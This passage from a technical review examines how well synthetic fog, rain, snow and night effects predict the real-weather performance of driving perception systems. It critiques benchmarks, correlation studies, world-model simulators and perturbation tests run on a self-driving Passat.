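Gurbindo and colleagues also tested on real ACDC images. Training on their edited images raised the score of the Faster R-CNN detector by 2 to 7 points in bad weather and by 9 points on clear images from another dataset. Two YOLO detectors improved little or got slightly worse. In both studies the largest improvement came in clear weather, which suggests that part of the benefit came from more varied training images rather than from learning about weather.

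### World models from driving companies

Some companies now generate entire drives instead of editing single images. They use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given the car's movements. *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a surround-camera model from the London company Wayve that lets the user set the weather, the time of day, and the position and size of other road users. In December 2025, Wayve launched a successor intended for evaluating driving systems, as James (2025) reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

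In February, Waymo (2026) presented a model that generates camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written prompt. The published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a snow-covered street lined with palm trees and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data.

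Generating camera and lidar data together could avoid the mismatched fog of the corruption benchmarks, but only if the lidar data degrades as it would in real fog. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements of lidar range in generated fog and no comparisons of driving results in generated and real weather.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes NVIDIA's model OmniDreams, which has single-camera and multi-camera versions, both adapted from the company's video model Cosmos-Predict 2.5. According to NVIDIA, the model was further trained on 21,000 hours of driving and can generate four camera views in real time. A prompt can change a scene to night or snow. In closed-loop tests it outputs only camera images, so it can't be used to test a system that relies on lidar.

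A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks the car and the scene and passes this information to OmniDreams, which draws the next images. This partly answers an objection by Baresi and colleagues, who consider purely generative simulators unsuitable for such tests because they may get collisions wrong. But an image can still differ from AlpaSim's record, for instance by omitting a pedestrian. The weather prompt goes to OmniDreams, so a prompt for snow doesn't by itself make the simulated road slippery.

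NVIDIA ran a vehicle detector and a lane detector on generated versions of 1,000 recorded clips to check that the images contain what they should. The published comparison covers three versions of OmniDreams but gives no scores for the original recordings, so it doesn't show how much detection suffers on generated video.

NVIDIA also tested four driving systems in 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. The systems ranked in the same order both times. This was a fairly easy test, because three of the four were the same system with four, two and one cameras, and more cameras should help in any usable simulator. NuRec is most reliable close to the original recording, so agreement with it is little evidence that OmniDreams is accurate in scenes that a prompt has turned to snow. Checking those scenes would require recordings of the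 same systems on real snowy roads.

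## Do models that withstand synthetic weather also withstand real weather?

NVIDIA's comparison ranked driving systems in the same order in two simulators, but that doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on real roads in bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a more direct check for semantic segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They ran the same models on altered images and on photographs taken in real bad weather, then compared the scores.

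The benchmark lists 26 models, from the U-Net of 2015 to the InternImage networks of 2023, all trained on the Cityscapes street photographs. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images, always at severity 3. They ran the same models on these corrupted images and on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored each model by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap measure also used in the Foggy Cityscapes tests.

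To compare the two sets of scores, they used the *Pearson correlation*, r:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's score on synthetic images, y is its score on real ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. The correlation r is 1 if the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Synthetic test | Real test | r | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
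|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | about 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | about 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | about 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | about 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | about 59% |

The last column converts r into the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher synthetic score also has the higher real score. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so choosing the model with the higher score on the fog or brightness corruption is only slightly better.

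Synthetic snow gave the most accurate ranking of the models, although it looks quite unlike the real snow in ACDC. Synthetic images can therefore be useful for comparing models even if they look unrealistic. The table has no synthetic counterpart for real rain because none of the 15 recipes produces rain.

The overall result doesn't depend on mIoU. With two other accuracy measures, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.86. A model's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

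### A correct ranking can hide a large loss

The Pearson correlation depends on how models score relative to one another. It stays the same if every synthetic score rises by 20 points, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose in real weather. The following scores are invented to illustrate this.

| Invented model | Clear weather | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 |
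| B | 78 | 66 | 42 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 30 |

The correlation between the two fog columns is exactly 1, and A ranks first and C last in both tests. But each model loses three times as many points in real fog as in synthetic fog. A developer who requires a score of at least 60 would accept all three models after the synthetic test, although all three score below 60 in real fog.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", and their average result supports this. The finding is useful because real test images take a long time to annotate. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *ACDC* that annotating one image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,000 hours for the dataset's 4,006 images. Synthetic corruptions reuse existing labels. A team with 26 candidate networks could use the synthetic average to discard the weakest and test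 only the rest on real images.

Someone still has to measure how much performance models lose in real weather, and for fog and night the matching synthetic recipes don't even rank the models well. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that researchers do not need to go out and photograph such conditions.

The correlations are also uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog against real fog, and from 0.40 to 0.85 for synthetic frost against real fog. These intervals overlap, so frost's apparent advantage over fog could be partly chance. But the models aren't independent, because six are different sizes of one design, SegFormer, and five are different sizes of another, InternImage.

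The models also vary widely in quality, which probably strengthens the correlation. It is easier to choose between a U-Net and a network eight years newer than between two recent networks with similar scores, which is the choice developers usually face.

### Brightness is a poor test of night

The correlation of 0.270 is between performance at night and performance in overexposed daylight, because the brightness corruption only lightens pictures. Such a weak correlation is a good reason not to use this corruption as a night test, but it is little evidence of how well artificial darkening, such as Automold's, or a night rendered in CARLA would predict performance on real nights.

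*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors and also concludes that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real shifts. It includes a separate "low light" corruption, which would be a closer match for night, but applies it only to the detectors, and it tests those only on synthetic images.

Results from ACDC suggest that training on one kind of bad daytime weather helps with another, but helps less at night. Sakaridis and colleagues trained copies of one network, DeepLabv3+, each on a single real condition. At night, the copies trained on fog, rain or snow scored between 38 and 46 per cent, compared with 59 for the copy trained on night images. In rain, the copies trained on fog and snow scored 64 and 69 per cent, much closer to the 74 of the copy trained on rain.

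A single robustness ranking can also hide opposite results in different conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues tested five networks trained on Cityscapes, without further training, and found that DeepLabv2 was the best at night and the worst in fog. Averaging over conditions would place it somewhere in the middle.

### What ACDC can serve as a yardstick for

Many of the studies in this reference judge synthetic weather against real weather from the ACDC dataset. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it in Switzerland over several days, on city streets, motorways and country roads. They drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS positions to match every bad-weather frame to a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint. Annotators could consult the clear frame to label objects that the weather had hidden.

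Each ACDC recording contains only one kind of difficulty, so the dataset has no rainy nights. It also has no measurements of rainfall. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, but the jury of models in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* still didn't accept every real image of rain and snow. Possible reasons include frames taken shortly after the rain had stopped and mistakes in the condition labels.

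The camera position also changed with the weather, from in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather to behind it in fog, rain and snow. Part of the difference between a clear frame and the matching rainy frame may therefore come from the windscreen and the drops on it. Drops on the glass are a realistic problem for a car with its camera inside, but a program that adds only falling rain to the clear frame can't reproduce them.

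A second dataset, *MUSES*, covers combinations of time of day and precipitation. It has 2,500 annotated camera images, with synchronised recordings from a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. Researchers could use it to check whether a result on ACDC holds for other recordings and other sensors.

### How much detectors lose in real weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five object detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam videos, and tested them on ACDC without adapting them. The score was the average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people, weighted equally. Detection was hardest at night, as the table shows. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the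 published scores for each class.

| Detector | Clear day, BDD100K | Night, ACDC | Drop | Drop for cars and people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 27.9 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 25.6 | 57.5 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 27.8 | 50.4 | 29.8 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 10.4 | 62.9 | 39.2 |

DETR had the largest drop, 62.9 per cent, but it already performed poorly in clear weather. The night images also contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. Half of each night score depends on those 79 vehicles. Without them, the drops are between 27 and 39 per cent, which is still a serious loss.

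Relative and absolute scores rank the detectors differently. Mahin and colleagues rate Faster R-CNN as the most robust because it kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80 per cent on average over the four conditions. YOLO11m kept 75 per cent but scored higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition, including night. A developer choosing between them for night use would want the detector that finds more objects, even if it loses a larger share of its clear-weather score.

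Three of the five detectors scored higher in ACDC's fog than on clear BDD100K images, and Faster R-CNN rose from 55.9 to 60.0 per cent. The study's formula records such gains as a drop of zero. Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so other differences between the datasets must have outweighed its effect. The cities, cameras and labelling rules also differed, although the four object classes had the same names. These differences affect the night scores too, so the true effect of darkness could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

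The rain results, which show declines of 19 to 35 per cent, also have a problem with the image count. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images but don't explain why this exceeds the 1,000 annotated ones that Sakaridis and colleagues describe in ACDC.

Comparing scores within ACDC removes the change of camera model, but the scenes still differ in more than weather. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a detector trained on ACDC's clear and bad-weather images had an average precision of 53.0 per cent on foggy images and 32.3 per cent on clear ones. The foggy scenes probably contained objects that were easier to find, or fewer labelled objects in the distance. Adding real rain images to the clear training images raised the fog score to 51.1 per cent, while adding real fog images raised it only to 44.6 per cent. This surprising result suggests that the fog score depends heavily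 on which few objects happen to appear.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, compared day and night images within BDD100K, so the labelling rules were the same, although the streets differed. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the car's software ignores any object that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering the threshold to bring night-time misses back to 20 per cent produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. These figures are closer to what a safety engineer needs than average precision, which combines the results at many thresholds.

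### Clear-weather scores as a baseline

A high correlation can arise even without simulated weather. The five detectors' scores on clear days have a correlation of 0.98 with their scores at night, and still 0.82 without DETR, which scores far below the others. Detectors that do better in one condition tend to do better in all of them, so a test can rank models correctly even if it doesn't measure how they handle weather.

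Clear-weather scores don't always predict how well a model will do in bad weather. HRNet, a segmentation network, has a published score of 80.4 per cent on Cityscapes, but the version trained only on Cityscapes reached 35.3 per cent in the ACDC tests. The older DeepLabv2 scored lower than HRNet on Cityscapes, at 65.1 per cent according to Sakaridis and colleagues, but higher on ACDC, at 38.0 per cent. After training on ACDC, HRNet was again well ahead, with 75.0 per cent compared with 55.3 for DeepLabv2.

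A synthetic weather test is worth running if it predicts performance in real bad weather better than the clear-weather score does. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the correlation between clear Cityscapes scores and ACDC scores, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.759 correlation reflects robustness to the corruptions rather than general model quality.

### Simulated rain with the right total and the wrong misses

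*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among recent studies to comparing losses directly. It presents CascadeRS, a program that uses estimated depth and a map of the ground to add reflections, puddles, haze and rain streaks to a photograph. Tijink and colleagues took a detector trained on Cityscapes and tested it on this rain, three older kinds of synthetic rain, and real rain from ACDC.

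The table gives average precision in per cent. A detection counts as correct in the overall score if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half. The scores by object size are lower because they also average over stricter overlap requirements. "Physics-based" is the renderer by Halder and colleagues described earlier, and TPSeNCE is a generative network.

| Images | Overall | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
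|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 61.3 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Real rain, ACDC | 41.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 10 | 59.6 | 5.3 | 29.0 | 55.5 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 90 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 48.2 |
| Physics-based, 20 mm/h | 54.6 | 4.9 | 25.7 | 53.9 |
| Physics-based, 100 mm/h | 25.0 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 29.5 |
| TPSeNCE | 54.3 | 4.1 | 24.8 | 54.2 |
| Cityscapes-Rain, light | 65.3 | 13.3 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
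| Cityscapes-Rain, heavy | 56.9 | 6.5 | 32.1 | 61.4 |

Synthetic rain can make the drop in a detector's score look far too small or far too large, depending on the program and its setting. Real rain lowered the overall score by 20 points, while TPSeNCE's rain lowered it by 7 and the heaviest physics-based rain by 36. The detector scored higher in light Cityscapes-Rain than in clear weather, probably because that dataset covers a different selection of street scenes.

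At intensity 90, CascadeRS gives almost exactly the same overall score as real rain, but the detector misses more small objects and fewer large ones than it does in real rain. Large objects in an image are mostly close to the car, so the test underestimates how often the detector misses the objects the car would need to brake for first. One likely reason is that simulated haze and streaks mainly hide distant objects, while drops on the windscreen can also cover near ones. Tijink and colleagues note that such drops are frequent in ACDC and that CascadeRS doesn't model them.

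The intensity of 90 was also chosen after the results were known. ACDC doesn't record how hard it was raining, so nobody can tell whether 90 matches the real rain or only produces a matching result. The CascadeRS images closest to ACDC's rain images, by a statistical measure of similarity, were those at intensity 10, which lowered the detector's score by less than 2 points.

The ranking of two segmentation networks also changed between clear weather and real rain. GCNet scored higher than SegFormer-B2 on clear Cityscapes images (71.6 per cent compared with 68.1) but lower in real rain (35.5 compared with 42.6). In rain simulated with CascadeRS, SegFormer's scores largely overlapped with its scores in real rain, while GCNet's fell more sharply, especially at high intensities.

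Training on synthetic weather can help with one task but not another. When Tijink and colleagues added CascadeRS images to the training data, both networks got better at finding the road in real rain, by 10 and 19 points. The same kind of training did not consistently improve object detection.

### What a stronger comparison needs

A stronger study would take pairs of clear and rainy images of the same place, add synthetic rain to the clear image, and run the same model on all three images. ACDC contains suitable pairs, though the traffic differs between the two drives. Scoring only fixed parts of the scene, such as roads, kerbs and signs, would avoid most of that difference. To test detection of cars and pedestrians, experimenters could park vehicles and place dummies in the same spots on both days.

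The synthetic and real weather also need the same measured intensity. Panwar and colleagues calibrated their synthetic fog to three densities, but they have no matching real recordings and advise validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts the strength of its synthetic rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the middle 80 per cent of the range found in real bad-weather photographs. This rules out extreme settings but, according to the benchmark's documentation, doesn't check whether models rank the same way in real weather. A visibility meter or rain gauge on the recording car would provide a physical value to match.

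With both in place, a study could report the error in each condition as well as the correlation across models. For a braking system, a useful figure would be the share of pedestrians missed within the stopping distance, in synthetic rain and in real rain of the same intensity. Xia and colleagues likewise call for checking both the simulated rain itself and whether perception responds to it as it does to real rain.

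The comparison should also cover several tasks and sensors. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained 3D object detectors with synthetic weather and tested them without retraining on K-Radar, a dataset of real drives. Averaged over six conditions, including fog, sleet and heavy snow, its new detector beat an earlier one, L4DR, by 2.7 points of average precision in one training set-up and by 3.6 in another. In a separate test without synthetic weather, the detectors were trained on real clear weather and light snow and tested on real heavy snow, and the new detector's lead grew to 7.4 points. Testing a third group of detectors, trained on clear weather and synthetic light snow, on the same heavy snow would show how far synthetic light snow can replace real light snow in training.

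## Simulated disturbances fed to a real car on a public street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street, to observe directly how perception errors affect a moving car. Scores on single images, such as those from ACDC, don't measure this. A detector may miss a parked car in one frame and find it in the next, with no effect on the drive, while a small steering error that persists can end in a crash.

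The researchers used 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar data. They applied each one to a recording, then to a recording replayed on the car's computers, and finally, if the perturbation ran fast enough, to live sensor data during a drive. The camera perturbations come from PerturbationDrive, a library that the same group had already tried in simulators.

### The same image changes in two simulators

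In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and tested 32. They set the strengths by eye, increasing each effect until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the strength just below that point as level 5 and divided the range into equal steps.

DAVE-2, a small neural network, controlled steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Donkey Car models a radio-controlled car. On unaltered images, DAVE-2 finished all ten test roads in both simulators. The table shows how often it finished on altered images, across ten roads and five strengths of alteration.

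| Image change | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |

The same snow effect appears dangerous in one simulator and nearly harmless in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute such differences to how the simulators model the car's motion. But they also trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each simulator, and the Udacity copy steered less smoothly, so the differences may come as much from the networks as from the physics.

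They then trained the Udacity network further on altered images and tested it in the simulator's own weather. Its success rate rose from 14 to 57 per cent in fog, from 42 to 78 in rain and from 35 to 78 in snow. It also rose from 64 to 78 per cent in clear weather, so part of the gain probably came from the two new roads used in the extra training. The reported rise under a dark sky was from 5 to 85 per cent, but the 5 is probably a misprint for 50, because the network failed only 7 times there and the other success rates and failure counts fit 14 test roads.

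Lambertenghi and colleagues warned that these gains might not carry over to real roads.

### The car, the street and the two driving systems

The Passat drove at 20 km/h on a 450-metre street with a speed limit of 30 km/h. The street has three curves and no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. Parked vehicles partly block the right-hand lane, so the car has to steer around them.

Two driving systems controlled the car in turn. One was a network modelled on DAVE-2, which computes a steering angle directly from the camera image. It was trained on 292,000 images recorded on 150 drives along the same street. The other was Autoware Mini, which uses lidar. It removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path between the boxes.

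For the offline test, the team used a 128-second recording with 3,840 camera images and 640 lidar point clouds. They compared the camera network's steering on each altered image with its steering on the original, squared the difference and averaged the results. For lidar, they took the objects the system had detected in the original data and counted how many it still detected in the altered data. Both scores measure how much a perturbation changes the output, not whether the original output was right.

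On the road, a run failed if the steering swung too wildly for the car to start, or if the car left the road, misjudged a curve or hit an obstacle. The team started with the strongest version of each perturbation and tried weaker ones only after a failure.

### Effects too slow for a moving car

The camera delivers 30 images a second and the lidar 5 point clouds, so a program has 33 milliseconds to alter an image and 200 to alter a point cloud. Any extra delay would itself disturb the driving. Adding fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds on average, and the car travels 1.6 metres in that time. In the simulator study, the fog stayed within the 33-millisecond limit, but the images had about a fifth as many pixels.

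Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded five camera perturbations, including fog and rain, from the road test because they were too slow. Snow, frost, smoke, sun glare, darkening and drops on the lens were fast enough. The road results for the camera network therefore don't cover simulated fog or falling rain.

The lidar weather models caused more trouble, and none of the full models of fog, rain or snow was run on the road. Two snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, long enough for the car to travel 123 and 200 metres. The other full models took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds. The study describes the third snow model as fast enough in one passage, but the published results list 0.87 seconds and no road run.

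### Replacing lidar fog with random deletion

To get lidar weather onto the road, the team wrote faster versions that delete points at random. A point at distance d survives with the probability

P(d) = exp(−αd)

where α sets the severity. The program also adds false points close to the sensor, to imitate reflections from droplets or flakes. This takes the same short time for every point, because the program doesn't have to follow each laser pulse through the fog.

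With α = 0.02 per metre, 82 per cent of the points survive at 10 metres and 37 per cent at 50. The formula resembles the one for the weakening of light, but its effect differs. In the physical fog model described earlier, an echo from 10 metres is still strong, so the lidar keeps nearly all of its points. At 50 metres, it loses all points on the darker of the two example surfaces and keeps those on the brighter one. Random deletion removes the same share of points from both surfaces, and it also removes some from a parked car right in front of the bumper.

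Autoware Mini kept 77 per cent of its detections in the fast fog, compared with 95 and 88 per cent in the two full fog models. On the road, it collided with obstacles in the fast fog at all three severities. Those collisions are poor evidence that it would collide in real fog, where the nearest obstacles would be easier to detect. The full snow models also gave inconsistent detection rates of 35, 43 and 96 per cent.

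### From the recording to the road

In the road tests, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations tested and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations caused a failure at one or more severities. The team then used *Spearman's rank correlation* to check how well the offline scores had predicted these failures. This measure is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

The camera network's offline steering error correlated with failure rate at 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lidar, lost detections correlated with failure rate at 0.40 (interval 0.16 to 0.61). Errors in the position of the lidar's bounding boxes had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.19 and an interval that includes zero.

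An offline score can therefore help in choosing which perturbations to try first, but it is wrong for many of them. The table lists six camera perturbations with their offline error, averaged over all five severities, in squared radians of steering-wheel angle.

| Perturbation | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at the four strongest severities |
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | Finished at the strongest severity |
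| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 0.65 | Finished at the strongest severity |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at the three strongest severities |
| Snow | 0.21 | Finished at the strongest severity |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | Failed at the strongest severity |

The squared steering error was more than three times as large with raindrops as with glass blur, yet the car finished with raindrops and failed with the blur. The two methods of simulating snow also gave opposite results, so calling a system "robust to snow" would be meaningless without naming the method. The car also finished with histogram equalisation, but it steered more erratically than in any other successful run, so finishing alone doesn't show that it drove well.

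In the lidar tests, too, detection counts were sometimes at odds with how the car drove. Random thinning reduced detections to 74 per cent, but the car still finished at the strongest severity. One kind of noise left 96 per cent of detections intact, yet the car failed at all three severities. During the drives, the team saw vehicles briefly disappear from the lidar system's output. The team suggests that this kept the planner from settling on a path, an effect that a count of detections over the whole drive can't show.

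Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst camera cases by offline error with the five worst by failure rate and found no overlap. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the car drove most combinations of perturbation and severity only once. The study lists 119 road runs for roughly as many combinations. The failure rate of a single run is either 0 or 100 per cent, and about half of the camera runs failed. If the team calculated the rate for each combination separately, dozens of cases tied for worst, so the choice of five was arbitrary. The correlations don't depend on that choice, though single runs make them less certain too.

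### How small steering errors grow

In closed loop, steering errors can add up from one image to the next. For example, a car might have 2.8 metres between its axles and a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far as its front wheels. If a network holds the steering wheel 15 degrees too far to the left, the front wheels point 1 degree too far left. The deviation grows with the square of the distance, so without a correction the car is 0.3 metres off its path after 10 metres and 1.2 metres off after 20. At 20 km/h, it covers those 20 metres in less than four seconds. The offline error is only 0.07, less than a third of the value for glass blur. If the same error alternated between left and right from frame to frame, the offline error would be identical, but the car would stay almost exactly on its path.

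Normally the network steers the car back when it is off-centre. A disturbance that weakens this response can be dangerous even if it hardly changes the steering when the car is centred. As the car drifts, its camera also captures views that are rare in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows theoretically that a network that imitates a driver can accumulate errors in proportion to the square of the driving time, because a mistake can happen at any step and affect every later step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the growth can be exponential, even when the car itself is easy to keep stable. Both results describe worst cases, and simple imitation often works well in practice.

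An average error also doesn't show where the errors occur. The Passat's camera failures clustered at the start of the route, in its middle section and near the end. Two seconds in a curve make up less than 2 per cent of the offline recording, so even a large error there barely raises the average. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in CARLA. Two networks had similar average errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or took the wrong direction.

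Among the half of the networks with the lowest offline errors, the correlation between average squared steering error and successful trips had a strength of only 0.39. Adding images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. Those images test whether a network steers back when the car is pointing the wrong way, which a recording from a well-driven car does not test.

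In another simulator study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) found that offline tests missed many safety violations, but that every large offline error led to a severe violation. That would let testers trust a bad offline result, but the Passat's run with raindrops suggests that they can't do so for every disturbance.

### Better offline scores and other vehicles

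Offline tests can use measures other than average steering error. NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, checks whether the path a system plans for the next four seconds would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight driving systems' published NAVSIM scores with the same systems' results in closed-loop CARLA tests and found a rank correlation of 0.90. For distance from the recorded path, the correlation across seven systems was −0.36, whereas a reliable error measure would have a correlation close to −1.

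That is encouraging, but eight systems is a small sample. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving performance less well across 82 variants of one system in CARLA. They propose giving more weight to errors on images where the network's output is uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. Their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with CARLA's driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Neither study shows that a better score would have picked out glass blur, because both compare different driving systems, whereas the Passat study compares different disturbances to the same system.

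Tests that start from simulated failures can make simulation look more accurate. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated camera and lidar faults in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and reproduced more than 60 per cent of the resulting safety violations on a physical car. This figure indicates how often the simulation raised false alarms, but not how often it missed faults that are dangerous on the road, which would worry a safety engineer more.

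Tests with a small indoor car showed both kinds of mismatch. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) placed one obstacle in a curve and another just after it. The table shows how many runs failed in pure simulation, with virtual obstacles inserted into the real car's sensor data, and with real obstacles.

| Driving system | Pure simulation | Virtual obstacles in real sensor data | Real obstacles |
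|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

When the team gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car finished all eight runs, so its failures came from perception. These results favour the method used on the Passat, which starts from real sensor data. But a virtual box in a well-lit room is much easier to draw correctly than rain, and it leaves the rest of the image real, whereas fog changes every pixel.

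### Training on altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also used the camera perturbations to improve the Passat's network. They made one altered copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity, and fine-tuned the network on the originals and copies together. They then tested the original and fine-tuned networks under real rather than simulated disturbances, driving the full route three times with each network in every condition.

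| Condition | Original network: runs finished | Fine-tuned network: runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network failed 11 of 12 runs and the fine-tuned network failed none. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. The team alternated between the two networks, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain the difference.

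The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the fine-tuned network also had a training set twice as large and more training time. It also drove slightly closer to the normal path in clear conditions. A third network, trained for just as long on an equal number of extra unaltered images, would show how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

Both networks also drove the tests on the same street where they had trained. The training drives took place in autumn and the tests in winter, with different parked cars but the same curves and buildings. The fine-tuned network may have learned to recognise this particular street through mud and glare, which would not help it on another street.

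Three runs per condition are too few to estimate reliably how often the fine-tuned network would fail. A network that failed 63 per cent of its drives would still have a 5 per cent chance of finishing three in a row. Even if all 12 difficult runs are pooled, a network that failed 22 per cent of its drives would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing them all. The 12 runs cover only 5.4 kilometres, and none took place in fog, in falling snow or at night.

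### Why crude effects can train well and measure badly

The artificial raindrops may have been more useful for training than for testing. The original network finished its route with artificial drops at the strongest severity, but with real drops it failed all three runs, after covering 35 to 61 per cent of the route. The comparison isn't exact, because the run with artificial drops used a shorter route on a different day. A developer who relied on the artificial drops would still have judged the network safe. Training on a mixture that included them was followed by three successful runs with real drops.

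In training, every altered image keeps the steering angle of the original. Because the same curve appears blurred, darkened, recoloured and partly covered, the network learns to rely on features that remain visible after most of these changes, such as the edge of the road. This can work even if none of the changes looks like rain. A useless effect adds some training time, and one that is far too strong may do little harm among 40 others.

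Measuring risk requires accurate simulation. If the artificial drops are too mild and the fast lidar fog simulation is too harsh, averaging the two results doesn't give a correct estimate for either condition.

Training on the perturbations also makes them a weaker test. A network trained on all 41 effects may score well because it has learned to handle those specific patterns. For an independent check, a developer could leave some kinds of perturbation out of the training set or, better, reserve recordings and drives in real bad weather for the final test.

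## Artificial rain on test tracks and what safety assessors ask of a simulation

On a test track with sprinklers, the car and its sensors are real and only the weather is artificial. The water wets the lens and the road and scatters the lidar's pulses, so nobody has to program these effects. The tester still has to know how hard it is raining on each part of the track and whether the drops resemble natural ones, and the setting on the control panel doesn't reliably show either.

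### Settings and measured rainfall at two European facilities

CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an outdoor track with a 210-metre acceleration lane, where 20 mobile sprinklers can make rain. Heavier rain needs more sprinklers per metre, so it covers a shorter stretch. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum length of 112 metres at a setting of 10 mm/h, 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h.

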